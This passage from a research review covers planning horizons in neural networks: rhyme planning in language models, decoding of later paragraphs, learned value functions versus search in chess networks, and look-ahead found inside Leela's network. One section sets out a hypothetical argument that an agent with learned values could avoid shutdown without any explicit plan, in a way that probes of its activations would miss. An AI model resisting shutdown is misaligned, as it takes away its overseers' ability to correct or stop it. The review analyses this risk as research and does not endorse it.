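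In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moves from the word to the line break at around layer 30. Patching a single layer at the line break redirected at most 63 per cent of the second lines. The uncertainty range is wide (48 to 78 per cent) because there were only five pairs. Steering produced the same pattern at higher rates.

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break. Replacing any single head's output there had no measurable effect. They ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word, and patched the top few together. Patching up to three heads changed the rhyme in almost no lines, but patching five changed it in 46 per cent, nearly three-quarters of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the best layer. Testing each head separately, or stopping at three, would therefore have missed the mechanism.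 A stricter test, which changed only what those five heads read from the rhyme word, redirected 57 per cent of lines. Random sets of heads had no effect.

### A rhyme stored as sounds

The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied mostly represented only a sound at the line break, whereas the model in Anthropic's example represented particular words. After a first line ending in "stayed", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model completed the couplet with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". At the end of the first line, it had one set of features for the vowel and another for the final "d". The vowel features responded to word fragments with various spellings.

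Neither set represents "laid". A researcher who searched the activations at the end of the first line for the planned word would probably find nothing and conclude that the model was improvising. This would be partly right, since the model may not have chosen a word yet, but it had already ruled out nearly every word in the language.

Storing a rhyme as separate sounds also takes fewer features. For example, a model with 15 vowel features and 20 consonant features, 35 in total, could specify 300 different endings. A separate feature for each ending would take 300 features, and one for each word would take thousands.

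The framework of Sutton and colleagues allows for subgoals like this, because an option can end in any of a set of states. A probe's target also needs to allow for a set of answers. If a rhyme constraint leaves 20 equally likely words, a probe that reads the constraint perfectly will name the exact word only 5 per cent of the time, but will always get the rhyme right. Ma and Rui scored their probes on both the exact word and the rhyme.

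To test whether the sound features matter, Hanna and Ameisen reversed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and boosted those of a different rhyme. In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, about 40 per cent of the second lines then ended in the new rhyme. This effect is substantial, given that even the largest of these models rhymed correctly only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention. Counting a matching vowel as a rhyme raised the rate to as much as 60 per cent. These figures probably understate how much the features matter, because the automatic rule for finding the features missed a fair number, which would have left some of the original rhyme in place.

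The models seem to use the sound features late in the second line. Near the end of that line, another group of features activates and makes the models attend to the end of the first line, which brings the sound information forward. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted this group near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two tokens early. When they suppressed it, those models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets they had completed correctly before. The models thus store the goal at the end of the first line but may not act on it until a few words before the rhyme.

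### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

Changing a rhyme in advance can show only forward planning. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word and the preceding line, and had the model fill in the missing word. For example, if the second line is "And stood for years, enduring every trick", the model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that the next word should rhyme with "brick". If it still tends to choose an "-ick" word, the earlier words in the line must make that ending more likely.

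All the models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which Maar and colleagues estimated from how often the other rhymes appeared. The shared topic of the two lines might explain some of this, since a poem about a house may use the same words whether or not it rhymes. The steered couplets help to rule this out, because their first lines were unchanged but their second lines pointed to the new rhyme nearly as often as normal second lines pointed to the original one.

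Hanna and Ameisen tested whether Qwen-3 models choose the earlier words of a line to lead up to its rhyme, and the results were mostly negative. They had the models write one second line normally and another while steered towards a new rhyme, then removed the last word of each. They then steered the models towards the new rhyme again and had them finish both lines. If the first steering had made the earlier words lead up to the new rhyme, the models should have reached that rhyme more often from the steered line, but they reached it equally often from both.

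Differences between the tests explain this disagreement better than differences between the models, because Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and continued to steer the model while it chose the last word. With two strong influences on the rhyme, a weak influence from the words in between would make little difference. Maar and colleagues removed both strong influences, so their test could detect a much weaker one.

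A second result from Hanna and Ameisen is consistent with a weak effect. When they showed a model its steered second line but no longer steered it, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for its original line. They warn that the figure of nearly 100 per cent is inflated, because they had selected couplets that the model rhymed successfully. In the larger models, steering changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did, so the goal does affect those words, even if they don't make it much easier to reach.

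Backward planning, where it occurs, seems to cover only a few words. In two of Maar and colleagues' examples, steering Gemma2 9B changed the end of one line from "every trick" to "sun and rain", and the end of another from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in golden light". Two attention heads accounted for 59 to 93 per cent of the effect in the four couplets analysed, and they usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few features in the larger Qwen-3 models that promoted a particular word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" in the phrase "in the night". When they boosted features like these in ordinary stories, the models sometimes produced whole phrases to fit the promoted word, such as "had a recurring dream".

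The Anthropic experiments suggest planning further ahead. In the rabbit couplet, the plan affected the choice of a comparison ("like a starving rabbit"), which forms the last four words of the line. This is stronger evidence of preparation than a changed final phrase, but it comes from a small number of worked examples in one model.

### Definitions, instruments and models

| Study | Instrument | Models | Where researchers could change the rhyme | Preparation in the words before it |
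|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Transcoder features | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Yes, in worked examples |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering with average differences | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Last word in all; line break mainly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Above chance in all |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Transcoder features and circuits | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of first line, mainly in the larger models | Little |
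| Ma and Rui | Linear probes and patching | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word in most; line break only in Gemma-3-27B | No direct test |

The largest apparent conflict comes from different definitions of planning. Maar and colleagues report planning in every model they tested, whereas Ma and Rui found a planning site at the line break in only one of 14 models. Their measurements are nearly the same. Both teams found that the last word controls the rhyme in the Qwen3 and Llama models, and that the line break also does so in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues count control from either position as forward planning. Ma and Rui looked for a position where the model forms its own representation of the ending, so they treat dependence on the last word as ordinary use of the prompt.

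Ma and Rui's description seems better for measuring a planning horizon. If a model uses the first line just before it needs a rhyme, it is looking back at a constraint already in the text. Maar and colleagues' evidence of planning in small models therefore comes mainly from the test with the first line removed, because last-minute rhyming can't explain that result.

Different methods can also give conflicting results on the same model. Jacopin tried to change rhymes in Gemma 2 2B with six methods, including steering and activation patching, and none produced the intended rhyme. The same kind of steering could change a factual answer from "Paris" to "Berlin", so the tool worked. Boosting transcoder features did change the rhyme. In the best case, it raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 48 per cent.

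Jacopin originally concluded that transcoders were necessary, but in a July 2026 revision limited this claim to the six methods tested, because Maar and colleagues had changed rhymes with steering. Jacopin also notes in the revision that intervening at the line break has no effect in this model. The successful intervention was at the last token of the prompt. In the main worked example, the rhyme word comes right after that token, so the result shows that the features can select the next word but reveals little about planning ahead.

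Some of the differences in results come from the models themselves. Two different methods detected control at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, but neither detected it in Qwen3-32B. Size doesn't explain the pattern, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break while Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. Nobody has identified which difference in design or training explains it.

### Paragraphs and whole responses

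Goals for longer texts are harder to study because researchers can't specify them as precisely as a rhyme. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the content of the next paragraph from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, at the paragraph break. They built two decoders to do this.

One decoder copies the activations at the break into a second run of the same model, which has no other text to go on, and lets it write. The other uses a linear map to convert the activations into a list of 1,024 numbers that summarises a passage, which a separate network called SONAR then turns back into text. The researchers compared the results with the paragraph that the model actually wrote, using a similarity score on which identical meaning scores 1:

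| Source of the text | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| Model with no information | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into a blank run | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph revealed | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | 0.55 |
| Same model with the full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break are therefore about as informative as the next five tokens, though this doesn't mean that the plan is five tokens long. The linear decoder recovered a subject in the right general area 76 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent when the researchers revealed ten tokens. But it reproduced moderately specific details only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when they revealed five. It therefore captured much more of the paragraph's topic than its details, as one would expect if the model stores a topic without fixing the exact sentences. A probe for exact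 tokens would have missed most of the information about the topic.

The decoder might instead be using the topic of the document so far, since successive paragraphs usually share a subject. The model with no information is an easy baseline to beat because it lacks even the topic.

Pochinkov and colleagues partly addressed this with texts that changed subject abruptly, such as from blockchain to Mayan architecture. They applied the copying method to Gemma-2-9B at each token around the break. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They call this behaviour relatively myopic, because the next topic becomes readable only when the model is about to start on it.

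That conclusion is reasonable for the activations at each token but weaker for the model as a whole. In a related experiment, the prompt specified a paragraph about cleaning a house and then one about either kidney disease or monster trucks. The model doesn't need to represent the second topic at every token of the first paragraph, because it can look back at the prompt when it reaches the break, just as most of the couplet models looked back at the rhyme word.

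The results for whole documents were weaker. The researchers summarised each of the model's responses as an outline and tried to decode the outline from the activations at the end of the prompt. The decoded outline matched the real one's general subject at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, but shared even minimal details with it in only 24 per cent. Pochinkov and colleagues treat any future content they can decode as planning. They acknowledge that a complex decoder might infer a plan the model doesn't have, and that failing to decode a plan doesn't prove that the model has none.

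Dong and colleagues predicted single properties of a whole response instead of reconstructing its text. These properties included the animal in a story, the response's length, the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution, the answer the model would give to a multiple-choice question after an explanation, and whether that answer would be right. The researchers trained small nonlinear probes on the activations for the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted all these properties better than chance, even when trained on one set of prompts and tested on another.

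The probes also predicted a response's length much better than the models did. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate how long their answers would be, the estimates from models without instruction training had almost no relation to the real lengths, and most other models' estimates were only slightly better. Asking a model about its plans could therefore understate them. But some of the probes' accuracy may come from the prompts, since some questions obviously call for longer answers than others.

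Hanna and Ameisen object that being able to decode a model's future output is not evidence of planning, since a model can write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on without a plan. They also repeated the animal experiment with an intervention. Their probe worked well on Llama-3-8B, one of the models Dong and colleagues had used. They took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied all the activations at the last token of one prompt into the other. If the model had chosen its animal there, the story should have switched to the other animal. The story switched less than 10 per cent of the time in every model tested, and more than 70 per cent of the stories kept their original animal.

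This shows that the information at the last token has little control over the choice, but the model could still have chosen the animal early. The patch left the rest of the prompt intact, including the story's opening sentence, and the model could have drawn on those earlier activations. Ma and Rui found the same pattern in most of their models, where patching the line break had almost no effect and patching the last word changed most of the rhymes.

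Another reason Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models were planning is that the words before the animal rarely depend on it. In one story "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and a small, curious cat would have fit just as well. This is a good argument against backward planning, but it has less bearing on the represented horizon, because a model could choose a fox at the start without that choice affecting any word before the noun.

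## Search replaced by learned value estimates

A network can act on distant consequences without representing a goal, such as a rhyme, or any other specific future event. It can do this if training has given it a good estimate of how things usually turn out from each position it could reach next. Researchers call such an estimate a value function.

### Why one step can be enough

Suppose an agent collects rewards as it moves from state to state, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by the discount γ. Without chance events, the value of a state s is

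V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, and s′ is the state that the action leads to. This is the Bellman equation. It defines the value of one state through the value of the next, which depends in turn on the state after that. If we keep replacing V(s′) with its own definition, we get

V(s) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards the agent collects if it always chooses well. V(s′) therefore already includes every later reward. An agent that compares R(s, a) + γV(s′) for each available action makes the same choice as one that works through every possible future to the end, as long as V is accurate.

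Suppose an agent is in a corridor, with a reward of 0.2 one step to its left and a reward of 1 twenty steps to its right. Reaching either reward ends the run, and each step after the first multiplies the reward by 0.95. Going left is worth 0.2, and going right is worth 0.95^19, or about 0.38, so the agent should go right. To make this choice, it needs only the stored value of the square to its right, which is 0.95^18, or about 0.40. It multiplies this value by 0.95 and compares it with 0.2.

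This agent has a look-ahead depth of 1 and an outcome horizon of 20. If the far reward had been 0.5 during training, going right would have been worth 0.19 and the agent would have gone left. Its first step therefore depends on a reward 20 steps away. With the original rewards, it would go right even if the far reward were 32 steps away.

A probe could predict all of this agent's moves, but only because every move is to the right. In a maze with twenty turns, a value function would guide the agent equally well, but the probe would predict only the next turn.

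The agent does the work of search during training and afterwards only looks up the result, which is called amortized planning. In the simplest method, after each step the agent replaces the stored value of the square it has left with the reward it received plus 0.95 times the stored value of the square it has entered. On its first trip to the far end, it learns that the last square before the reward is worth 1. On its second trip, it learns that the square before that one is worth 0.95. After 19 trips, the value of the square beside the start also reflects the reward.

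### Trading search for evaluation

The same equation shows that a deep search and a good evaluation can be interchangeable. Write TV for the evaluation that results from looking one step ahead and applying V to the states found there:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Searching n steps ahead and applying V at the end means doing this n times, which gives TⁿV. Now suppose that training has produced a better evaluation, W = T^d V, which is V backed up d times. An agent that searches one step with W computes

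TW = T(T^d V) = T^(d+1) V

An agent that searches d + 1 steps with V computes exactly this. The two agents assign the same values to their options and, if they break ties the same way, always make the same move. For chess, T takes the best option for the player on the player's own turns and the worst on the opponent's, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

In the corridor, an agent whose evaluation is zero for every square has to search 20 steps ahead to find the far reward, but an agent that has backed up this evaluation 19 times has to search only one step. Both agents move the same way, so inferring search depth from behaviour requires an assumption about the evaluation.

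### Chess without search

Chess has far too many positions to store a value for each, so a network has to estimate them. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can do this. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches many moves ahead, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This gave them 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a particular move. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce them.

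The largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, receives a position and a legal move and predicts which of 128 equal ranges contains Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, without examining the opponent's replies, and plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site, and 2299 against other programs. On the Elo scale used for these ratings, a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 76 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games while programs play on, because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and because ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

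The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for its teacher, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. A puzzle counted as solved only if the network found every move of the solution. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers.

The tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between chess programs shows the trade between search and evaluation in practice. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles, both combine neural networks with a tree search that tries out sequences of moves:

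| Program | Value network alone | With 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela's value network without any search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search. But search added more than 400 points to each program, so neither value function is accurate enough to replace it. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a similar gain for a weaker model, ChessLFM. Searching to depth three raised its rating from 1687 to 2001 but made each move take about 30 times as long. In the same tests, Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network, with 9 million parameters, scored 2403 without search.

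### Layers and look-ahead

The program looks only one move ahead, but the network might still simulate further moves inside a forward pass. Each layer could then carry the simulation a little further, and networks with more layers should play better. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers in a smaller network while keeping the number of parameters the same:

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
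| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Depth clearly helps up to about eight layers, and then the scores level off. The dip at four layers has no obvious explanation, so the smaller differences may not mean much. Extra layers would help a network simulate moves in sequence, but they would also help it recognise more complicated patterns. The levelling-off doesn't rule out simulation either, because the deeper networks had to be narrower to keep the same number of parameters. This experiment therefore can't show how far the networks look ahead, although other researchers have found evidence of internal look-ahead in a similar network from the Leela project.

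### Winning without a winning line

The network of Ruoss and colleagues has a strange weakness in winning positions, where it does not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the researchers converted all such reports to a 100 per cent chance of winning.

In one game against a human rated 2145, the 9-million-parameter version could have forced mate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five. On its next turn, it would evaluate the moves again with no record of the line it had started, and might switch to another. A network that keeps switching can draw or even lose a game it was winning.

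To prevent this on Lichess, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rated all five above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed. The rating of 2895 therefore reflects some help from Stockfish in finishing games.

In these positions, the network is right about the result but isn't committed to a particular way of reaching it. A probe for its move four turns later could fail completely, because the network doesn't have to settle that move in advance. A test of whether the network follows a consistent line would also underestimate how distant the consequences that affect its choices are.

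The choice of training labels is part of the cause. Without a discount, every square between the two ends of the corridor would be worth 1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer a step forward to a step back. With the discount, the value rises with each step towards the far reward, so the agent walks straight to it. If the labels had rated a mate in three slightly above a mate in five, the chess network would have had a similar reason to prefer moves that bring mate closer.

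### Results from newer networks

More recent networks play better and use less computation. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a 191-million-parameter network to predict the moves and results in games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. They compared it with the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues, whose rating they fixed at 2299:

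| Network and method | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues, comparing values | 2299 | 94.2% |
| Chessformer, one forward pass | 2374 | 93.5% |
| Chessformer, comparing values | 2466 | 97.2% |

In the version with one forward pass, the network outputs a move directly and the program doesn't compare the options. This version needs less than a fiftieth of the computation of the older network. The networks' ratings depend heavily on their opponents. *CHSM8* tested the networks of Ruoss and colleagues against Stockfish and found ratings between 2403 and 2584, with the 136-million-parameter version rated above the largest.

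Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, took Leela's released Chessformer network and trained it further by having it play against itself without search. This raised its rating by up to about 17 points. They also measured how often the original network, in single forward passes, found every move of a forced mate:

| Length of forced mate | Every move correct | Implied accuracy on the first move |
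|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The last column roughly estimates how often the network finds the first move of a mate. Once it has found that move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four, so the estimate for a mate in five is 58.0 divided by 77.2, or about three times in four. This assumes that the remaining positions are about as hard as other mates in four. If the estimate is roughly right, much of the fall in the middle column comes from having to find five correct moves in a row. A researcher who required 60 per cent of lines to be fully correct would report a horizon of four moves.

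Puzzle results can also be a misleading guide to how well a network plays full games. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of the network only on puzzles. It solved 96.8 per cent of a large test set, compared with 93.9 per cent for the original, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Calculating a short forced win and judging which positions will turn out well are evidently different skills, and a network can get better at the first while getting worse at the second.

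They also object to the label "grandmaster" for networks like these. The label rests on fast online games and matches between programs, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports the only other result, a five-game match in which Leela's network won every game against a player rated a little over 2100.

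A learned evaluation, computed in one forward pass, can be right about an outcome that a very deep search gets wrong. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position against Stockfish, built a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break. Their network gave the position a 76 per cent chance of a draw. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its own advantage at +7. Its rating stayed above +3, which normally means a more than 99 per cent chance of winning, for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw. This is a single, hand-picked example.

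Learned values need a lot of training data to work this well. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on only 100,000 games. A network that compared the values of legal moves solved 24 per cent of puzzles, while one that learned to predict the next few moves and positions along with its own move solved 58 per cent. A network with a 100-simulation tree search solved 21 per cent. However, the 9-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues, trained on a hundred times as many games, solved 88.9 per cent of a similar puzzle set without being trained to predict future positions. Representing the next steps seems to help most when a network hasn't seen enough games to learn good values.

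### Planning or habit

People disagree about whether a network that relies on learned values is planning. One view is that it is, in the sense that matters for long-range incentives. On this view, if consequences twenty steps away determine what the agent does now, that dependence should concern anyone worried about those consequences, whether or not the agent imagined the steps in between.

The other view is that stored values are habits. The corridor agent goes right because going right used to lead to a reward, and it would keep going right for some time after the far reward was removed. An agent that plans would notice the change and turn left. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes the need to relearn when the environment changes as a general weakness of agents that learn values or actions directly from experience.

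Psychologists distinguish search from reliance on stored values with revaluation experiments, in which a distant outcome changes and the subject learns about the change without repeating the whole journey. Suppose we place the corridor agent next to the far end, let it discover that the reward there is now only 0.1, and return it to the start. An agent that searches with an up-to-date model of the corridor calculates that going right is now worth 0.04 and goes left. An agent that relies on stored values has corrected the value of only the last square or so. It still goes right because the square beside the start keeps its old value of 0.40.

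There is also an intermediate possibility, the successor representation, which *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits to Dayan. Instead of storing how much reward lies ahead, the agent stores how often it expects to visit each state, with later visits discounted. *Reward Bases* derives this from the definition of value. If r is the list of rewards in all states and T is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another, then

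V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

Here I is the identity matrix, and the table M stores expected visits separately from rewards. For a step to the right, the corridor agent's entry for the far end is 0.95^19, or about 0.38. When the reward there drops to 0.1, the agent multiplies it by 0.38, gets about 0.04 and turns left immediately. But if a wall blocks the corridor instead, the entry stays at 0.38 until the agent has made enough trips to correct it.

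Two kinds of change can therefore distinguish three kinds of agent. In each case below, the agent learns of the change near the far end and then returns to the start:

| What the agent uses | Far reward shrinks | A wall blocks the way |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | Still goes right | Still goes right |
| Successor representation | Goes left | Still goes right |
| Search with a model | Goes left | Goes left |

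The successor representation also makes a represented horizon harder to measure. It encodes states twenty steps away, so a probe for places the agent will visit could find them. But like the Sokoban agent's arrows, it doesn't encode when the agent will reach them, so a probe for the move at step 20 might find nothing.

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, ran both kinds of test on people. Volunteers learned which of two starting pictures led, through a middle picture, to the larger reward. The researchers then swapped either the rewards or the connections between pictures, showed the volunteers only the later part of each sequence, and had them choose again between the starting pictures. The volunteers changed their preference more when the rewards were swapped than when the connections were, and more in both cases than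 when nothing was swapped. Stored values alone would produce no change in either case, and search alone would produce equal changes, so people seem to combine a successor representation with some search. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* uses simulations to examine another possibility, that people rely on search but learn new rewards faster than new connections.

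### Revaluation tests on trained networks

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) adapts the revaluation test to artificial agents, and Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified it in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. The agent first learns that one exit pays 4 and another pays 2, so it heads for the first from most places. The first exit's reward then falls to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around that exit, which it can't leave without ending the run. The researchers then test whether it heads for the second exit from outside the zone. To pass, it has to apply what it learned about the new reward in places it hasn't visited since the change, which *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes as a key characteristic of model-based behaviour.

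Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of their environment. Both adapted poorly, as a third such agent, MuZero, had in the 2020 study. An agent that has a model must also use it to update the right values. In a small grid world, three simple agents with learned models did equally well before the change, but only one adapted. It kept recalculating the values of squares chosen at random from the whole grid. Another recalculated only the value of the square it was standing on, so the effect of the change never spread beyond the zone around the exit. The third predicted two steps at a time, but based its predictions on how it had behaved before the change.

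These tests let the agent keep learning after the change. A chess network's parameters are usually fixed once training ends, so it can respond to a new outcome only if its input describes that outcome. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran the closest equivalent in chess. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best moves, then had it play Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all.

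The network came last in a Horde tournament against weakened versions of a search program that uses its rules. The network's Lichess rating was 1178 in Horde, compared with 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, which changes only the starting arrangement of the pieces. The poor results in Horde are only weak evidence that a learned habit failed, because the positions were unfamiliar and the network's input, which describes only the board, didn't indicate that Black's goal had changed. The network won more often as Black, with the new goal and the usual pieces (76 of 250 games), than as White, with the usual goal and a board full of pawns (31 of 250).

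Revaluation tests measure how quickly an agent's choices follow a change in a distant outcome, but they don't measure how distant an outcome can be and still influence those choices. The corridor agent fails the test but still has an outcome horizon of twenty steps for the rewards it encountered in training. Such an agent adapts badly, as the habit view holds, and it isn't planning by Bush and colleagues' definition, because it forms no sequence of actions. But in situations that resemble its training, it has the same long-range incentives as an agent that searches.

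### What the discount reveals

For an agent trained with a discount γ, the discount roughly indicates the outcome horizon. The weights on successive rewards are 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1 − γ). An agent with a discount of 0.95 therefore gives the whole future as much weight as 20 undiscounted steps. A reward 20 steps away counts for a little over a third of its full value.

| Discount γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Steps until a reward counts half | Steps until it counts 1% |
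|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

A researcher can read this number from the training settings without examining the network, but it isn't a strict limit. A large enough reward can matter at a greater distance, just as the corridor agent would walk 32 steps for a reward five times the size of the near one. The true outcome horizon may also be shorter than the discount implies, because the agent hasn't learned accurate values for distant outcomes or because its training runs ended too soon to reach them.

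The discount used in training does not show how far ahead a network looks. When Miłosz and colleagues trained their network through self-play, each update compared the network's estimates of the result before and after a single move. They used no discount, so the estimates referred to the end of the game, which could last up to 512 plies (moves by one player).

### An argument about staying in operation

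The same reasoning applies to AI systems that might resist being switched off. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs, and its discount is 0.99. Continuing to run is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. The agent gets a single offer of 5 extra points now, in exchange for a 10 per cent chance of being switched off straight afterwards. Refusing is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100, which is 100. Accepting is worth 6 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 100, which is 95.1, so the agent refuses. With a discount of 0.9, refusing would be worth 10 and accepting 14.1, so it would accept.

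An agent with accurate stored values could choose to avoid shutdown with a look-ahead depth of one. States that often came before a shutdown in training would have lower values, so the agent would tend to avoid them without needing to represent the steps it would miss or have any concept of being switched off. A researcher who searched its activations for a plan to stay in operation would find none, because the preference would consist only of differences between value estimates.

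The argument holds only if training includes shutdowns, or events much like them, and those events reduce the reward used in training. The warning signs also have to look similar after training, since stored values adapt poorly to new circumstances. Such an agent might ignore a new method of switching it off, or keep avoiding an old one after running no longer earned it reward. None of the chess, grid-world or human experiments tests whether a trained network acquires a preference for avoiding shutdown, so this remains an argument about what could happen.

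## Look-ahead found inside a chess network

A network with good learned values doesn't need to look ahead, but it may do so anyway. The best evidence comes from the policy output of Leela's network, which gives a probability for every legal move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this output without Leela's usual tree search to test whether a single forward pass takes future moves into account. They found that it does in some positions, but how far ahead it appears to look depends on which squares, puzzles and lines of play researchers test.

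### A hidden state for every square

Leela's network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It has a hidden state for each of the 64 squares, with 768 activations per square. To score a move, the network uses only the final hidden states of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square).

This gave Jenner and colleagues an idea of where to look for later moves. If the network stores its next move on the squares involved in that move, it may also store each later move on the squares involved in it.

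The paper uses "move" to mean a ply. The first ply is the move Leela is choosing, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is Leela's next move. In the main example, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook goes to h4 with checkmate. Chess players would call this mate in two, but the paper counts it as three moves.

### Disrupting the third ply

Activation patching requires a second position that differs from the first in an important detail. Jenner and colleagues created candidates by adding a pawn, removing one, or moving another piece. They kept changes that made Leela reject the original best move but had little effect on a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters. Such changes should have more effect on a network that looks ahead than on one that relies on simple rules of thumb.

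They then patched in the hidden state of one square from the altered position, one layer at a time, and measured how much this reduced the log odds of the right move. The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that Leela assigns to the move.

At layer 10, patching the target square of the third ply reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The comparison square was the most affected other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the target of the first ply. Patching it reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

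In later layers, the first ply's target square mattered most, so the network seems to move information there from the third ply's target square. One attention head in layer 12 helps move it. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which control how much information passes between them. Zeroing the weight from the third ply's target square to the first's reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 had a much smaller effect.

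The network also seems to compute what the third ply would lead to. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads that attend along the paths of knights, bishops or rooks. If the third ply was a rook move, for example, they cut the connections out of its target square in the rook heads, so those heads couldn't pass on what a rook there would attack. They kept the connection back to the rook's starting square so that the network could still take the move itself into account. In 60 per cent of puzzles longer than three plies, this reduced the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5. Cutting the same connections in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

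Together, these interventions are strong evidence that the network represents moves up to at least the third ply in many of the puzzles. They are weaker evidence of how it uses the third ply. In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan (2024) that the network might start from a desirable checkmate and prepare for it, or might consider several first moves and evaluate each by what could follow. The experiments don't distinguish between these two possibilities.

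### A probe copied from an attention head

To test whether the activations specify the third ply, Jenner and colleagues copied the form of the head in layer 12. An attention head compares two hidden states by multiplying them together through learned matrices. Their probe does the same, but with matrices of its own:

P(t₃ = y) ∝ exp(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third plies, y is a candidate for t₃, and h_y and h_t₁ are the hidden states of squares y and t₁. The matrices U and V each reduce a hidden state from 768 numbers to 32. The probe takes the dot product of the two reduced states, so a square scores highly if its reduced state matches that of t₁. The probe is bilinear because every term multiplies an activation from one square by an activation from the other.

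After layer 12, the probe found the third ply's target square 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe on a network with random weights was right 15 per cent of the time, and guessing a square at random would be right less than 2 per cent of the time.

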